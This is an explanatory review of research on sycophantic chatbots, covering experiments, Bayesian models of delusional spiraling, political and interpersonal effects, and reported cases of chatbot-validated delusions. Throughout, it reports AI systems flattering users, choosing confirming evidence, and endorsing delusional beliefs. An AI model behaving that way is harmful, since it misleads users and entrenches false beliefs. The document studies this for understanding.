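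In a later experiment, reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), the same team gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot answered each one, and half of its answers were wrong. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, while others got one that added emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" to the same content. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

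The chatbot's warmth did not significantly change how often people checked. Most of the variation was between individuals, with 82 people visiting websites other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 never doing so. A moderate effect of warmth remains possible, because the estimate is imprecise and participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm.

Warmth made people more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers, roughly doubling the odds (p = 0.03). The estimate for correct answers was almost as large but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). A friendly tone may therefore increase agreement in general, which does harm only when the chatbot is wrong. Tone may also matter less than content. Cheng and colleagues found that a reply taking the user's side swayed people's judgments about as much in a machine-like tone as in a friendly one.

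People who trusted chatbots more visited fewer outside sites, and trust predicted this checking much better than warmth did. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so some participants may have trusted the chatbot less because they had checked its answers and caught mistakes. If trust reduces checking, agreement could reduce it too, since participants in two of Cheng's experiments rated an agreeable chatbot 6 to 9% more trustworthy than a disagreeing one. Neither team followed the same people from agreement through trust to checking. Visits to ordinary websites did not predict more accurate answers, perhaps because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which the web was misleading.

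## Can an agreeable chatbot mislead someone who only wants the truth?

A chatbot that sides with its users could entrench their beliefs even if they reason well and have no stake in the answer. Showing this requires a standard for how far a piece of evidence ought to move someone, and Bayes' rule provides one. In its simplest form it works with odds, so a belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the idea is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

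Suppose a woman suspects that a new medicine is causing her headaches, and puts the chance at 50%. She asks an honest adviser, who confirms such suspicions 80% of the time when they are true and 30% of the time when they are false. A "yes" from him multiplies her odds by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67, which raises her estimate to 73%. If two more equally reliable advisers independently agree, her estimate should rise to 88% and then 95%.

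An adviser who says yes to everyone is just as likely to confirm a false suspicion as a true one, so the ratio is 1 and his answer should not change the asker's belief. But if she thinks he is honest, she will update her belief as much as if he were. The table also includes an adviser who flatters half the time and answers honestly the other half.

| Confirmations | She thinks the adviser is honest | She knows he flatters half the time | She knows he always confirms |
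|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 58% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 66% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 50% |

Three confirmations from an adviser who flatters half the time provide about as much evidence as one from an honest adviser. If the medicine is harmless, honest advisers would confirm her suspicion three times in a row in only 2.7% of cases, compared with 27% for advisers who flatter half the time and 100% for those who always flatter. In each case she applies the same rule correctly to what she believes about her advisers, and she is misled only if that belief is wrong.

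### When the examples follow the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, apply this reasoning to chatbots that choose which evidence to show. Call the user's current hypothesis h\*. The chatbot draws an example d from p(d | h\*), the examples one would expect to see if h\* were true. The user assumes that the example came from p(d | true process), meaning the world as it is, and updates her belief in each hypothesis h in the usual way:

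p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

On average, each example then changes the logarithm of her odds for h\* against a rival h by:

Σ p(d | h\*) × ln [p(d | h\*) / p(d | h)]

This sum is never negative, and it is zero only if the two hypotheses predict the same examples. Her certainty about h\* therefore tends to rise with every example that could tell the two apart. The sum doesn't depend on the true process, so her certainty rises in the same way whether h\* is right or wrong.

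Wason's number task shows how much an agreeable chatbot can mislead a user. Suppose the true rule is "three even numbers", the user guesses "even numbers going up by two", and all numbers run from 2 to 20. Only eight sequences fit her guess, while 1,000 fit the true rule. If the chatbot picks 8, 10, 12 to match her guess but she thinks it is drawing examples at random, her odds for the guess should rise by a factor of 125, because that sequence has a 1 in 8 chance under her guess and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the true rule. A truly random example, such as 14, 2, 8, would almost always refute her guess.

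Batista and Griffiths ran a version of this task with 557 people, in which the hidden rule was even numbers. Participants got examples from a chatbot over several rounds and rated how likely their guess was to be right. One group used an unmodified GPT model. For the other groups, the chatbot gave either examples that fitted the participant's guess, examples that went against it, or random examples of the true rule.

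Only 5.9% of people using the unmodified chatbot discovered the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples. Between the first and third rounds, confidence rose by 5.4 points with the unmodified chatbot and 9.5 points with the one that deliberately confirmed guesses. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 points with random examples. All the confirming examples fit the rule, so the chatbot misled people without telling them anything false.

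Batista and Griffiths conclude that default behaviour was equivalent to open confirmation, both for discovery and for confidence. Their test for discovery was lenient, because it counted any difference within 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. A discovery rate of 5.9% would have counted as equivalent to one three times as high. The estimated difference was smaller, with a 90% interval from −3.4 to 8.2 points, but one chatbot could still have been considerably worse than the other.

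The unmodified chatbot's effect on confidence was also modest, at 0.24 standard deviations. Most of the difference in confidence between people who used it and people who saw random examples arose because the random examples lowered confidence. In this task, the chatbot did more to keep people from finding out that their guesses were wrong than to make them more confident. It may also have been following instructions, since a request for help with a guess can be read as a request for examples that fit it.

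Something similar may happen in ordinary discussion. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with a chatbot. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with a chatbot told to put accuracy before agreement, and in 3.6% of those with the default version. But it also fell in 9.7% of those with the most sycophantic version, so agreement can't be the whole explanation.

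### How agreement can feed on itself

In a long conversation, the user's opinions shape the chatbot's replies, which then shape the opinions the user states next. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this loop to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who used a chatbot for help at work and a few weeks later was convinced that the world around him was not real.

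The simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and in the model they are. She starts out 50% sure that they are. In each round she states an opinion with a probability equal to her current belief in it, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial reply reports one of them at random. A sycophantic reply reports whichever fact best supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing one if necessary. The sycophancy rate is the chance that a reply is sycophantic.

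The user thinks every reply is impartial, so each one shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4) toward one answer or the other. Once one answer has twelve more replies in its favor than the other, she is more than 99% certain of it. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes that certain of the false answer within 100 rounds.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but they were significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of 10%. At 100%, half the simulated users ended up certain that vaccines were dangerous. The other half became certain of the truth, but only because they had leaned that way by chance early on. UNU's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* calls the spiral "structurally guaranteed", which the simulations contradict.

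Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It too led some users to false certainty, but fewer than the agreeable chatbot did at every rate. Agreement therefore added to the harm from false statements, because each reply made the user more likely to state the same opinion again.

Real conversations show signs of a loop like this. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chat logs in which users expressed delusions, such as the belief that they had made the chatbot sentient. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbots had no influence on the users. But these conversations had already gone badly, so we can't tell from them how often the loop starts.

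### Would truthfulness or a warning stop the spiral?

A chatbot that can report only true facts can still mislead a user by choosing which ones to mention. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, restricting the chatbot to true facts made catastrophic spirals rarer, but they remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even at a sycophancy rate of 10%.

In the model, when the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot can agree with her if at least one of its two facts points that way. The chance of that is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, while an impartial chatbot would report a misleading fact 40% of the time. When she says that vaccines are safe, the sycophantic chatbot can support her 84% of the time. On average, its replies move her toward the truth if her belief in it is above about 29%, and away from it if her belief is lower. A user who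 starts at 50% falls below that level once she has seen three more misleading facts than accurate ones. Most users still come to believe the truth, but an unlucky run of early replies can be enough to leave someone convinced that vaccines are dangerous.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She estimates the rate from its replies while also judging whether vaccines are safe. Catastrophic spirals became much rarer, but at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50% they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. They declined once the sycophancy rate reached about 60%, because constant agreement is easy to detect. A sycophantic chatbot that stated only truths misled these informed users more often than one that invented facts, probably because selected truths look more like honest reporting.

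There is also a mathematical limit on how often such a user can be badly misled. Her picture of the chatbot is correct except for the rate, which she treats as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If vaccines are safe, her odds that they are dangerous start at 1 and stay at 1 on average, because she updates correctly. Averaged over the possible rates, those odds can therefore reach 99 to 1 in at most one conversation in 99. Knowing how the chatbot works reduces the share of users misled this badly from as much as half, among those who suspect nothing, to at most about 1%. With hundreds of millions of users, 1% would still be millions of people.

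The informed user mainly loses information. When she faces a very sycophantic chatbot, her belief stays near 50% because she has no reliable source. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) adds a second person who talks to her afterwards and takes what she says at face value. Informed users almost never became deluded themselves, yet they affected this listener 85 to 95% as much as naive users did. Konigsberg calls this contagion and argues that moderate-sounding bias is harder for a listener to notice. But his measure counts any departure from what the listener would have believed if the first user had talked to an impartial chatbot. It therefore counts a user as contagious if she learned nothing and has less truth to pass on, even if she spreads no falsehood.

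### Do real users behave like the ones in the model?

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. That holds only if real people are in the same situation as the ideal reasoner and differ from her in ways that make them easier to mislead. But some departures from ideal reasoning would protect them. A stubborn person who gives each reply half the weight it seems to deserve would reach 99% certainty only when one side had 23 more replies than the other, instead of 12. She would also be slower to learn the truth from an honest source.

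People may also discount a chatbot's agreement without being warned about it. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever they said. After the first question, using the chatbot was optional. In the standard group, 94% used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 58% in the group with the agreeable version.

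Carro deliberately exaggerated the chatbot's agreement in this experiment and excluded participants whose agreeable chatbot had malfunctioned by giving accurate answers. Among participants who never saw the correct answers, 16 followed the agreeable chatbot on all three questions, even though 15 of them said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate. But following a chatbot that agrees with you just means keeping your own answer, so they may not have been relying on it at all.

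Subtler agreement, by contrast, seems to increase trust. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts, participants trusted the agreeable chatbot more than the critical one. Individuals also differ. One participant in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) compared a chatbot that always agrees to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously, while another was fine with a chatbot adjusting to a user who had good arguments.

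Averages can hide such differences. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke in which people estimated something from a selected sample of evidence. Most either ignored the selection completely or corrected for it fully. If chatbot users divide in the same way, three empty confirmations would leave some of them at 95% and others at 50%, with almost nobody near an average of 73%.

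A warning might move people from the first group to the second. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A stronger version added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

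Both banners reduced trust in the chatbot's morals, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. Participants' belief that they had been in the right fell by only 0.08 and 0.09, which could easily be chance. The warnings may still have had a meaningful effect on that belief, because the 95% intervals include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, and Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand to dismiss a label's effect only if they could rule out 0.15. But the warnings clearly did much less than in the simulations. The simulated user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and can calculate how much to discount them, while people who see a banner have to guess.

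The user in the model also has nobody else to ask. After three worthless confirmations, the woman with headaches is 95% confident in her belief. If three honest advisers then all disagree with her, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence to 31%, but it would have fallen to 2% if she had never spoken to the flatterer. Outside evidence can correct her belief, but she needs more of it than she would have without the flattery. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a mathematical extension of this work, likewise finds that reliable outside sources can free a user from a false belief that flattery sustains. This assumes that she looks for such sources, which nearly a third of the participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment never did, and that her search terms don't just return results that agree with her.

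Contrary facts can also come from the chatbot itself. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that advice from a measurably sycophantic chatbot still moved people away from their initial leanings on average, because it contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. In Chandra's model, a sycophantic reply contains a single fact chosen to please, whereas a real answer can run to several paragraphs and include reasons for doubt even if it opens by agreeing with the user. The simulations therefore show that a spiral is possible without any irrationality, but they don't show how often it happens, as The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* points out.

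### Biased evidence and biased reasoning

If agreeable evidence can entrench someone who wants only the truth, entrenchment after a chat is not enough to show motivated reasoning. The woman with headaches may even hope she is wrong to suspect her medicine, because it works and she would like to keep taking it. An agreeable chatbot could still convince her that the medicine is to blame, whereas motivated reasoning would push her toward finding another cause.

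To understand cases like hers, researchers could have people discuss their suspicions with an equally agreeable chatbot, and compare how much confidence rises in those they hope are true and those they hope are false. If it rose equally, the chatbot's slanted evidence would be enough to explain the effect. If it rose more for the suspicions they hope are true, people's wishes would be contributing too. Batista and Griffiths' number task comes close to testing the effect of slanted evidence alone, since people have little reason to care whether a rule concerns even numbers, and they still kept their wrong guesses.

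Uneven ratings of evidence are ambiguous for a similar reason. Suppose two people read the same report from an unfamiliar source, and each thinks there is a 50% chance that the source is reliable. A reliable source is right 90% of the time and an unreliable one 50%. Someone who was already 95% sure of the opposite should put the chance that the source is reliable at 22%, and someone who was 95% sure of what the report says should put it at 63%. Neither of them prefers either answer. They disagree about the source because they already disagreed about the facts, and an agreeable chatbot may have given them those opinions.

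Motives could still affect how much people discount flattery. A user who knows that her chatbot tends to agree with her may remember this when she dislikes its answer and forget it when she likes it. This would explain why participants in Sharma, Liao and Xiao's study noticed a chatbot's slant more readily when it went against their views. But they may instead have sincerely thought their own side was right and mistaken agreement for accuracy. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to tell people exactly how often a chatbot flatters and see whether they discount good and bad news equally.

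## Do agreeable chatbots make people more extreme or more certain?

Only experiments with real people can test whether flattery entrenches beliefs, since simulations can show only that it might. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models.

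In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of it, had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. One group talked to the chatbot without special instructions. The researchers told the chatbot to validate the views of a second group and to question those of a third. The control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people and GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal health care.

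The agreeing chatbot made people slightly more extreme and more certain. Extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, according to Iyer (2025) in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The disagreeing chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. If supporters and opponents of gun control each moved 2.68 points toward their own end of a 100-point scale, the polarization measure D would be about 5.4 points higher after the agreeing chatbot than after a chat about pets.

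The ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase how extreme people's attitudes were, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would. Conlon and Schwardmann summarize the experiments as finding no effect of standard models, and say that the openly agreeing and disagreeing chatbots only "sometimes" shifted attitudes. Their summary of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots is more cautious than the abstract by Rathje and colleagues.

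A small effect of the ordinary chatbot remains possible. With about 270 people in each group of the first experiment, the rule of thumb 16/d² gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. Rating attitudes beforehand makes the test more sensitive. If people's ratings before and after correlate at 0.9, which is plausible for a subject like gun control, the detectable difference falls to:

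0.24 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.10

That is still about three times the 0.035 shift that the extra one-sided queries in Sharma, Liao and Xiao's study would probably produce. So these experiments show that a chatbot can entrench political views if someone instructs it to agree, but they give no sign that GPT-4o did so without that instruction.

### Facts and validation

An agreeable chatbot usually combines validation with facts. It tells a supporter of gun control that her concern is thoughtful, and it gives her figures on gun deaths. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment, which had 1,183 participants and used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some participants talked to an agreeing or disagreeing chatbot that supplied facts, while others talked to one that only validated or challenged them.

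Iyer reports that when the chatbot supplied facts, people who used the agreeing version ended up more extreme than people who used the disagreeing version. When it supplied no facts, there was no difference between the two groups. Validation instead affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Finding a significant difference with facts and a nonsignificant one without them is weaker evidence than directly testing whether the two gaps differ. But the results fit what other researchers have found. In Batista and Griffiths' number task, selected examples were enough to keep people from discovering that their guesses were wrong.

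If chatbots change beliefs mainly through the facts they present, search engines can affect beliefs in much the same way. Someone who searches for "gun control saves lives" can get a page of evidence for one side, and Leung and Urminsky found that such pages change beliefs. Chatbots can also praise the user, which a page of links can't, but on this account praise mainly affects whether people come back for more conversations, and the facts in those conversations affect what they believe.

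Praise may also change people's beliefs about themselves. Rathje and colleagues' participants were more inclined to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to an agreeing chatbot. Most people would like to believe this, so this change is closer to motivated reasoning than a change of opinion on immigration is. Facts about immigration are also unlikely to make people see themselves as more empathetic.

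Participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, much as people did with Sharma's slanted chatbots. The disagreeing chatbots still made them less extreme and less certain, so participants evidently did not ignore sources they rated badly, as in Guess and Coppock's death-penalty experiment.

### Who was right in a quarrel?

Agreement had much larger effects when people asked about their own conduct. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts, based on Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong, according to readers. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants in all three experiments then rated how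 right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair things.

The table gives the difference between the agreeing and the disapproving reply or chatbot, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
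| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The live chat's confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.26 implies a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the effect on people's belief that they were right was roughly 0.6 standard deviations. The effect on willingness to repair was less than half as large, at about 0.26. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of people who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

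Approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. This may partly explain their effect, since the chatbot gets only the user's account of a quarrel. People trusted a reply less and rated its quality lower when it was labelled as written by AI rather than by a human, but it swayed them just as much.

None of these experiments included a search engine, a neutral chatbot or a group that got no advice, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from agreement. Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral baseline partly because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The average ratings for each chatbot offer a clue, and they can be worked out from the reported percentages. In the live chat, the agreeing chatbot raised people's belief that they were right by 1.04 points, or 25%, compared with the disapproving one, so the averages must have been about 4.2 with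 the disapproving chatbot (1.04 / 0.25) and 5.2 with the agreeing one. The same arithmetic gives 3.3 and 5.3 for the experiment that varied tone, and 3.6 and 5.1 for the one that varied the label.

Approval thus left people at about the same level in every experiment, and the experiments differed mainly in how far disapproval lowered that level. Disapproval lowered it least when the conflict was real. People may resist criticism more when they have a stake in having been right, which would be motivated reasoning. But Cheng and colleagues had chosen the imagined conflicts because readers blamed the writer, while some participants with a real conflict may have been in the right and had good reason to reject a chatbot's criticism.

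If people fresh from a real quarrel would rate themselves at 5.2 without talking to anyone, then the agreeing chatbot changed nothing and the disapproving one produced the whole difference. If they would rate themselves at 4.2, the agreeing chatbot produced all of it. For politics, Rathje and colleagues' control group suggests that agreement accounted for 2.68 of the 4.96 points between the two chatbots, or about 54%. The same share in the live chat would give agreement an effect of about 0.55 points, but quarrels and gun control may not work alike.

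The agreeing chatbot in the live chat approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, so the result is more relevant to ordinary use than Rathje and colleagues' result for a chatbot instructed to agree. Their ordinary chatbot may have looked harmless because a model can readily side with users about a cancelled dinner and still give both sides on abortion, though Timoneda found that answers on abortion also vary between systems.

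### Does it matter whose side the chatbot is on?

Partisans might dismiss what a chatbot tells them if they think it favors the other side. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested this with 705 Americans and two chatbots that searched the web to fact-check political headlines. One chatbot was told to reflect left-leaning principles and the other right-leaning ones. Each could search only outlets that shared its leaning, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left and Fox News and Breitbart for the right. Participants saw the names of some of these outlets before they started, and most recognized which way each chatbot leaned.

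In the main experiment, 412 people rated how much they trusted eight headlines on a five-point scale. They then checked four with one chatbot and four with the other, and rated all eight again. People mostly followed the verdict, whichever chatbot gave it. Trust rose by an average of 0.93 points when a chatbot correctly called a headline true and fell by an average of 0.78 when it correctly called one false.

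Whether the chatbot shared the participant's politics made no difference for false headlines. For true ones, trust rose slightly more when it did, with a Cliff's delta of 0.11. Cliff's delta is the chance that a randomly chosen rating change from one group exceeds one from the other, minus the chance of the reverse, so 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap.

A clearer difference appeared when a true headline suited the other party. Trust in these headlines rose less among participants who saw the chatbot as politically distant than among those who saw it as moderately close (a Cliff's delta of 0.27, a small effect). Participants who saw it as distant may have wanted the news to be false, or they may just have thought the chatbot less reliable.

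The experiment by He and colleagues varied only the chatbots' politics, not how readily they agreed with users, so it does not show what effect a flattering fact-checker would have. Both chatbots had to consult independent fact-checking sites where possible, and both usually gave the correct verdict, so the right-leaning chatbot often told conservatives that headlines they liked were false.

Their participants also believed the chatbots when they were wrong. Trust in a true headline fell 0.96 points when a chatbot called it false, as much as it would have risen after a correct verdict. Trust in false headlines rose 0.45 points when a chatbot called them true. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot in between, so some people may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. Even so, the results look more like deference to the chatbot than like partisans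 defending their beliefs. Such deference makes people vulnerable to a chatbot that fits its verdicts to what they already think.

### Do people choose the chatbot that agrees with them?

Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study consistently preferred agreeing chatbots to disagreeing ones when they had a choice. That doesn't mean people want as much agreement as possible, because a chatbot told to challenge everything a person says is tiring to talk to. Conlon and Schwardmann found that making a chatbot more sycophantic than usual lowered people's interest in using it again.

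In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), 877 people read conversations between users and chatbots and rated the chatbots' behaviour. These raters liked a chatbot less when it seemed obsequious, but more when it seemed excited.

He and colleagues let another 293 people choose between the left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers. Among liberals, 88.8% took the left-leaning one, and among conservatives, 64.2% took the right-leaning one. Since 75.4% of moderates also chose the left-leaning chatbot, it must have had some appeal apart from politics, perhaps because its list of outlets looked more familiar. The geometric mean of the odds for liberals and conservatives removes a general pull of this kind:

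√[(88.8 / 11.2) × (64.2 / 35.8)] ≈ 3.8

The odds of choosing the chatbot on one's own side were therefore about 3.8 to 1. That is about twice the 1.92 to 1 that Hart and colleagues found for agreeable reading in general, and higher than the roughly 2.3 to 1 implied by their figure for political issues. The comparison is loose because participants in the study by He and colleagues chose one tool for eight headlines, while most participants in Hart and colleagues' data chose individual articles. People may also have picked the chatbot whose sources they trusted to be accurate. Whether the chatbot they chose matched their politics had little influence on how they judged the headlines.

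People don't always look for agreement when they use a chatbot. Conference notes on snurb.info describe a study in which participants watched a one-sided video in favour of nuclear power and then questioned ChatGPT about it. The video's slant annoyed them, and some wanted confirmation of what they already believed. But more than half of their prompts were neutral, and they used only a small share to look specifically for arguments on one side. They expected ChatGPT to agree with them and deliberately tried to prevent that. About 53% of ChatGPT's responses were ambivalent about nuclear power.

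This is more encouraging than Sharma's study, where people asked chatbots more slanted questions than they asked a search engine. The video may explain some of the difference, because a viewer who has just noticed one-sidedness is more alert to it. The participants also knew that researchers would see their prompts. But this study shows that some users know about sycophancy and change their questions because of it, which the naive users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations cannot do.

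### What happens with longer use?

Most of these experiments measure opinions right after a single conversation, so they can't show whether the effects last or build up. But if every conversation added 2.68 points of extremity, someone halfway between neutral and the end of a 100-point scale would reach the end after ten conversations. Many people have had far more conversations than that without becoming so extreme, so either the effect fades between conversations, later conversations add less, or ordinary chatbots don't produce it at all.

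Research that follows people for weeks has looked at personal relationships more than politics. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations, including one that followed a representative American sample for three weeks. Sycophantic chatbots gave people the emotional support they would normally expect from someone close. Afterwards, participants thought it would be harder to get close friends and family to understand them and were less inclined to discuss the problem again.

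Over the weeks, the chatbots continued to make people feel good in the moment, but people became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Their intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that they may be wrong, did not increase.

Losing interest in a second opinion could affect people's beliefs more than any single flattering answer. The woman with headaches, for example, may never ask an honest adviser if an agreeable chatbot makes her feel the question is settled. But Ibrahim and colleagues studied personal problems, and people may be less easily satisfied about whether a reactor is safe.

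A chatbot used for months also collects more information about its user. Calacci, a researcher quoted by Penn State on Jain and colleagues' study of political mirroring, says nobody yet knows the benefits or risks of long interactions with models that resemble the user.

### Reported cases of delusion

The most alarming reports about agreeable chatbots concern people who lost touch with reality. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review of what the press calls "AI psychosis", describes a typical course: a person starts with practical questions and moves on to personal ones, then the chatbot affirms an unusual belief and the person elaborates on it. This exchange repeats until the person has withdrawn from the reality other people share. "AI psychosis" is not a formal diagnosis, and much of what researchers know about it comes from journalists.

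Other accounts come from court cases. According to *Fatal deception*, a lawsuit alleges that when Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old who worked in cybersecurity, believed he had invented a way to travel faster than light, a chatbot validated his belief. Because a lawsuit gives one party's account, chat logs such as those analysed in *The Dynamics of Delusion* are better evidence. They preserve both sides of the conversation.

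*Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue longer when the chatbot endorsed a delusion or ascribed grand significance to the user. The endorsement may have kept people talking, or people deep in a delusion may write more and give the chatbot more to endorse. According to the review, writers use "sycophancy" for several different things, including agreeing with a belief, elaborating on it and mirroring the user's emotions. A chatbot that invents new details for a delusion may do more harm than one that just says "that sounds exciting", but a single count of sycophantic messages doesn't distinguish between them.

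Case reports can't establish that a chatbot caused a psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* illustrates the difficulty, because drugs can bring on mania and delusions by themselves, and no one can know whether the patient would have recovered sooner without the chatbot. Often it isn't clear whether the illness or the heavy chatbot use came first. Someone in the early stages of mania may sleep less, talk more and spend whole nights with a chatbot, so heavy use can be a symptom as well as a cause. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and errors, but they call this mechanism provisional.

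Case reports also cannot show how common the problem is, because journalists and doctors write about conversations that ended badly, not those in which a user mentioned a strange idea and got a sensible reply. The case report on manic psychosis cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania each week. OpenAI used automated analysis of conversations, which can misclassify people, and its estimate includes everyone with such signs, whatever the cause.

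Many cases would occur even if chatbots had no effect. OpenAI's figures imply about 800 million weekly users at the time. Suppose 2 in 10,000 of them would have a first psychotic episode in a given year whatever technology they used. That would be 160,000 people, and a fair number would probably discuss their new beliefs with a chatbot while they were falling ill. Some of these conversations would look just like the published cases.

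To find out whether chatbots add to that number, researchers would need to compare rates of new illness among similar people with different levels of chatbot use, or follow people at high risk over time. To tell whether chatbots are worse than search engines, they would also need records of what people with emerging delusions read online before chatbots existed. Forums and websites have long offered support for unusual beliefs, but people had to find them and could not count on a reply with new evidence at any hour.

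## Why do ordinary chatbots often pull people away from their starting view?

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment with 1,510 American adults and 30 decision tasks, and found that even a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. They took the tasks from an earlier project by other economists, which kept them from picking ones that favoured a particular result. For example, participants split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, gave part of $3 to a stranger, estimated a tax bill, or rated a policy that would raise household incomes but cause 10% inflation.

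Each participant did ten tasks. For each one, they first said which way they were leaning, such as toward giving the stranger a little or a lot. They were then randomly assigned to decide at once or to talk for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, but one was also instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning. Each chat opened with a prewritten message stating the person's leaning, and only 14% of people edited it, so the chatbots nearly always had this information.

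The measure of polarization works like D, introduced earlier. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average final choice of people who had leaned toward a higher number with that of people who had leaned toward a lower one. Without a chat, the two groups ended 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of the first group by 0.113 and raised those of the second by 0.103:

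change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 ≈ −0.22 standard deviations

It therefore closed about a fifth of the gap. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because people who didn't chat also stated a leaning first.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Extra likelihood of raising an argument if it supported the user (percentage points) | 29 | 59 |
| Share of its arguments that supported the user | 62% | 77% |
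| Change in the gap compared with no chat (standard deviations) | −0.22 | −0.03 |

Sycophancy pushed people apart in that the more sycophantic chatbot removed most of the depolarization. But that chatbot did not polarize choices compared with no chat. Its estimated effect of −0.03 is indistinguishable from zero, and the 95% confidence interval rules out an increase in polarization of more than about 0.04. If polarization rises in a straight line with the share of arguments that support the user, a chatbot would start to polarize choices once that share reached about 80%. This threshold is extrapolated from two averages, but by this estimate the more sycophantic chatbot was close to it.

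The 0.22 figure is probably somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and nearly everyone who leaned toward an option would have chosen it anyway, so any random changes of mind brought the groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with ratings of how sure people were, the overall effect shrank by about a third, to 0.13.

### What outweighs the flattery?

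Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that useful information outweighed the flattery. The best evidence for this comes from the seven tasks with a correct answer, such as the tax bill. On those tasks, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot than with no chat. Longer deliberation doesn't seem to explain the convergence, which was no greater on tasks where people took more time.

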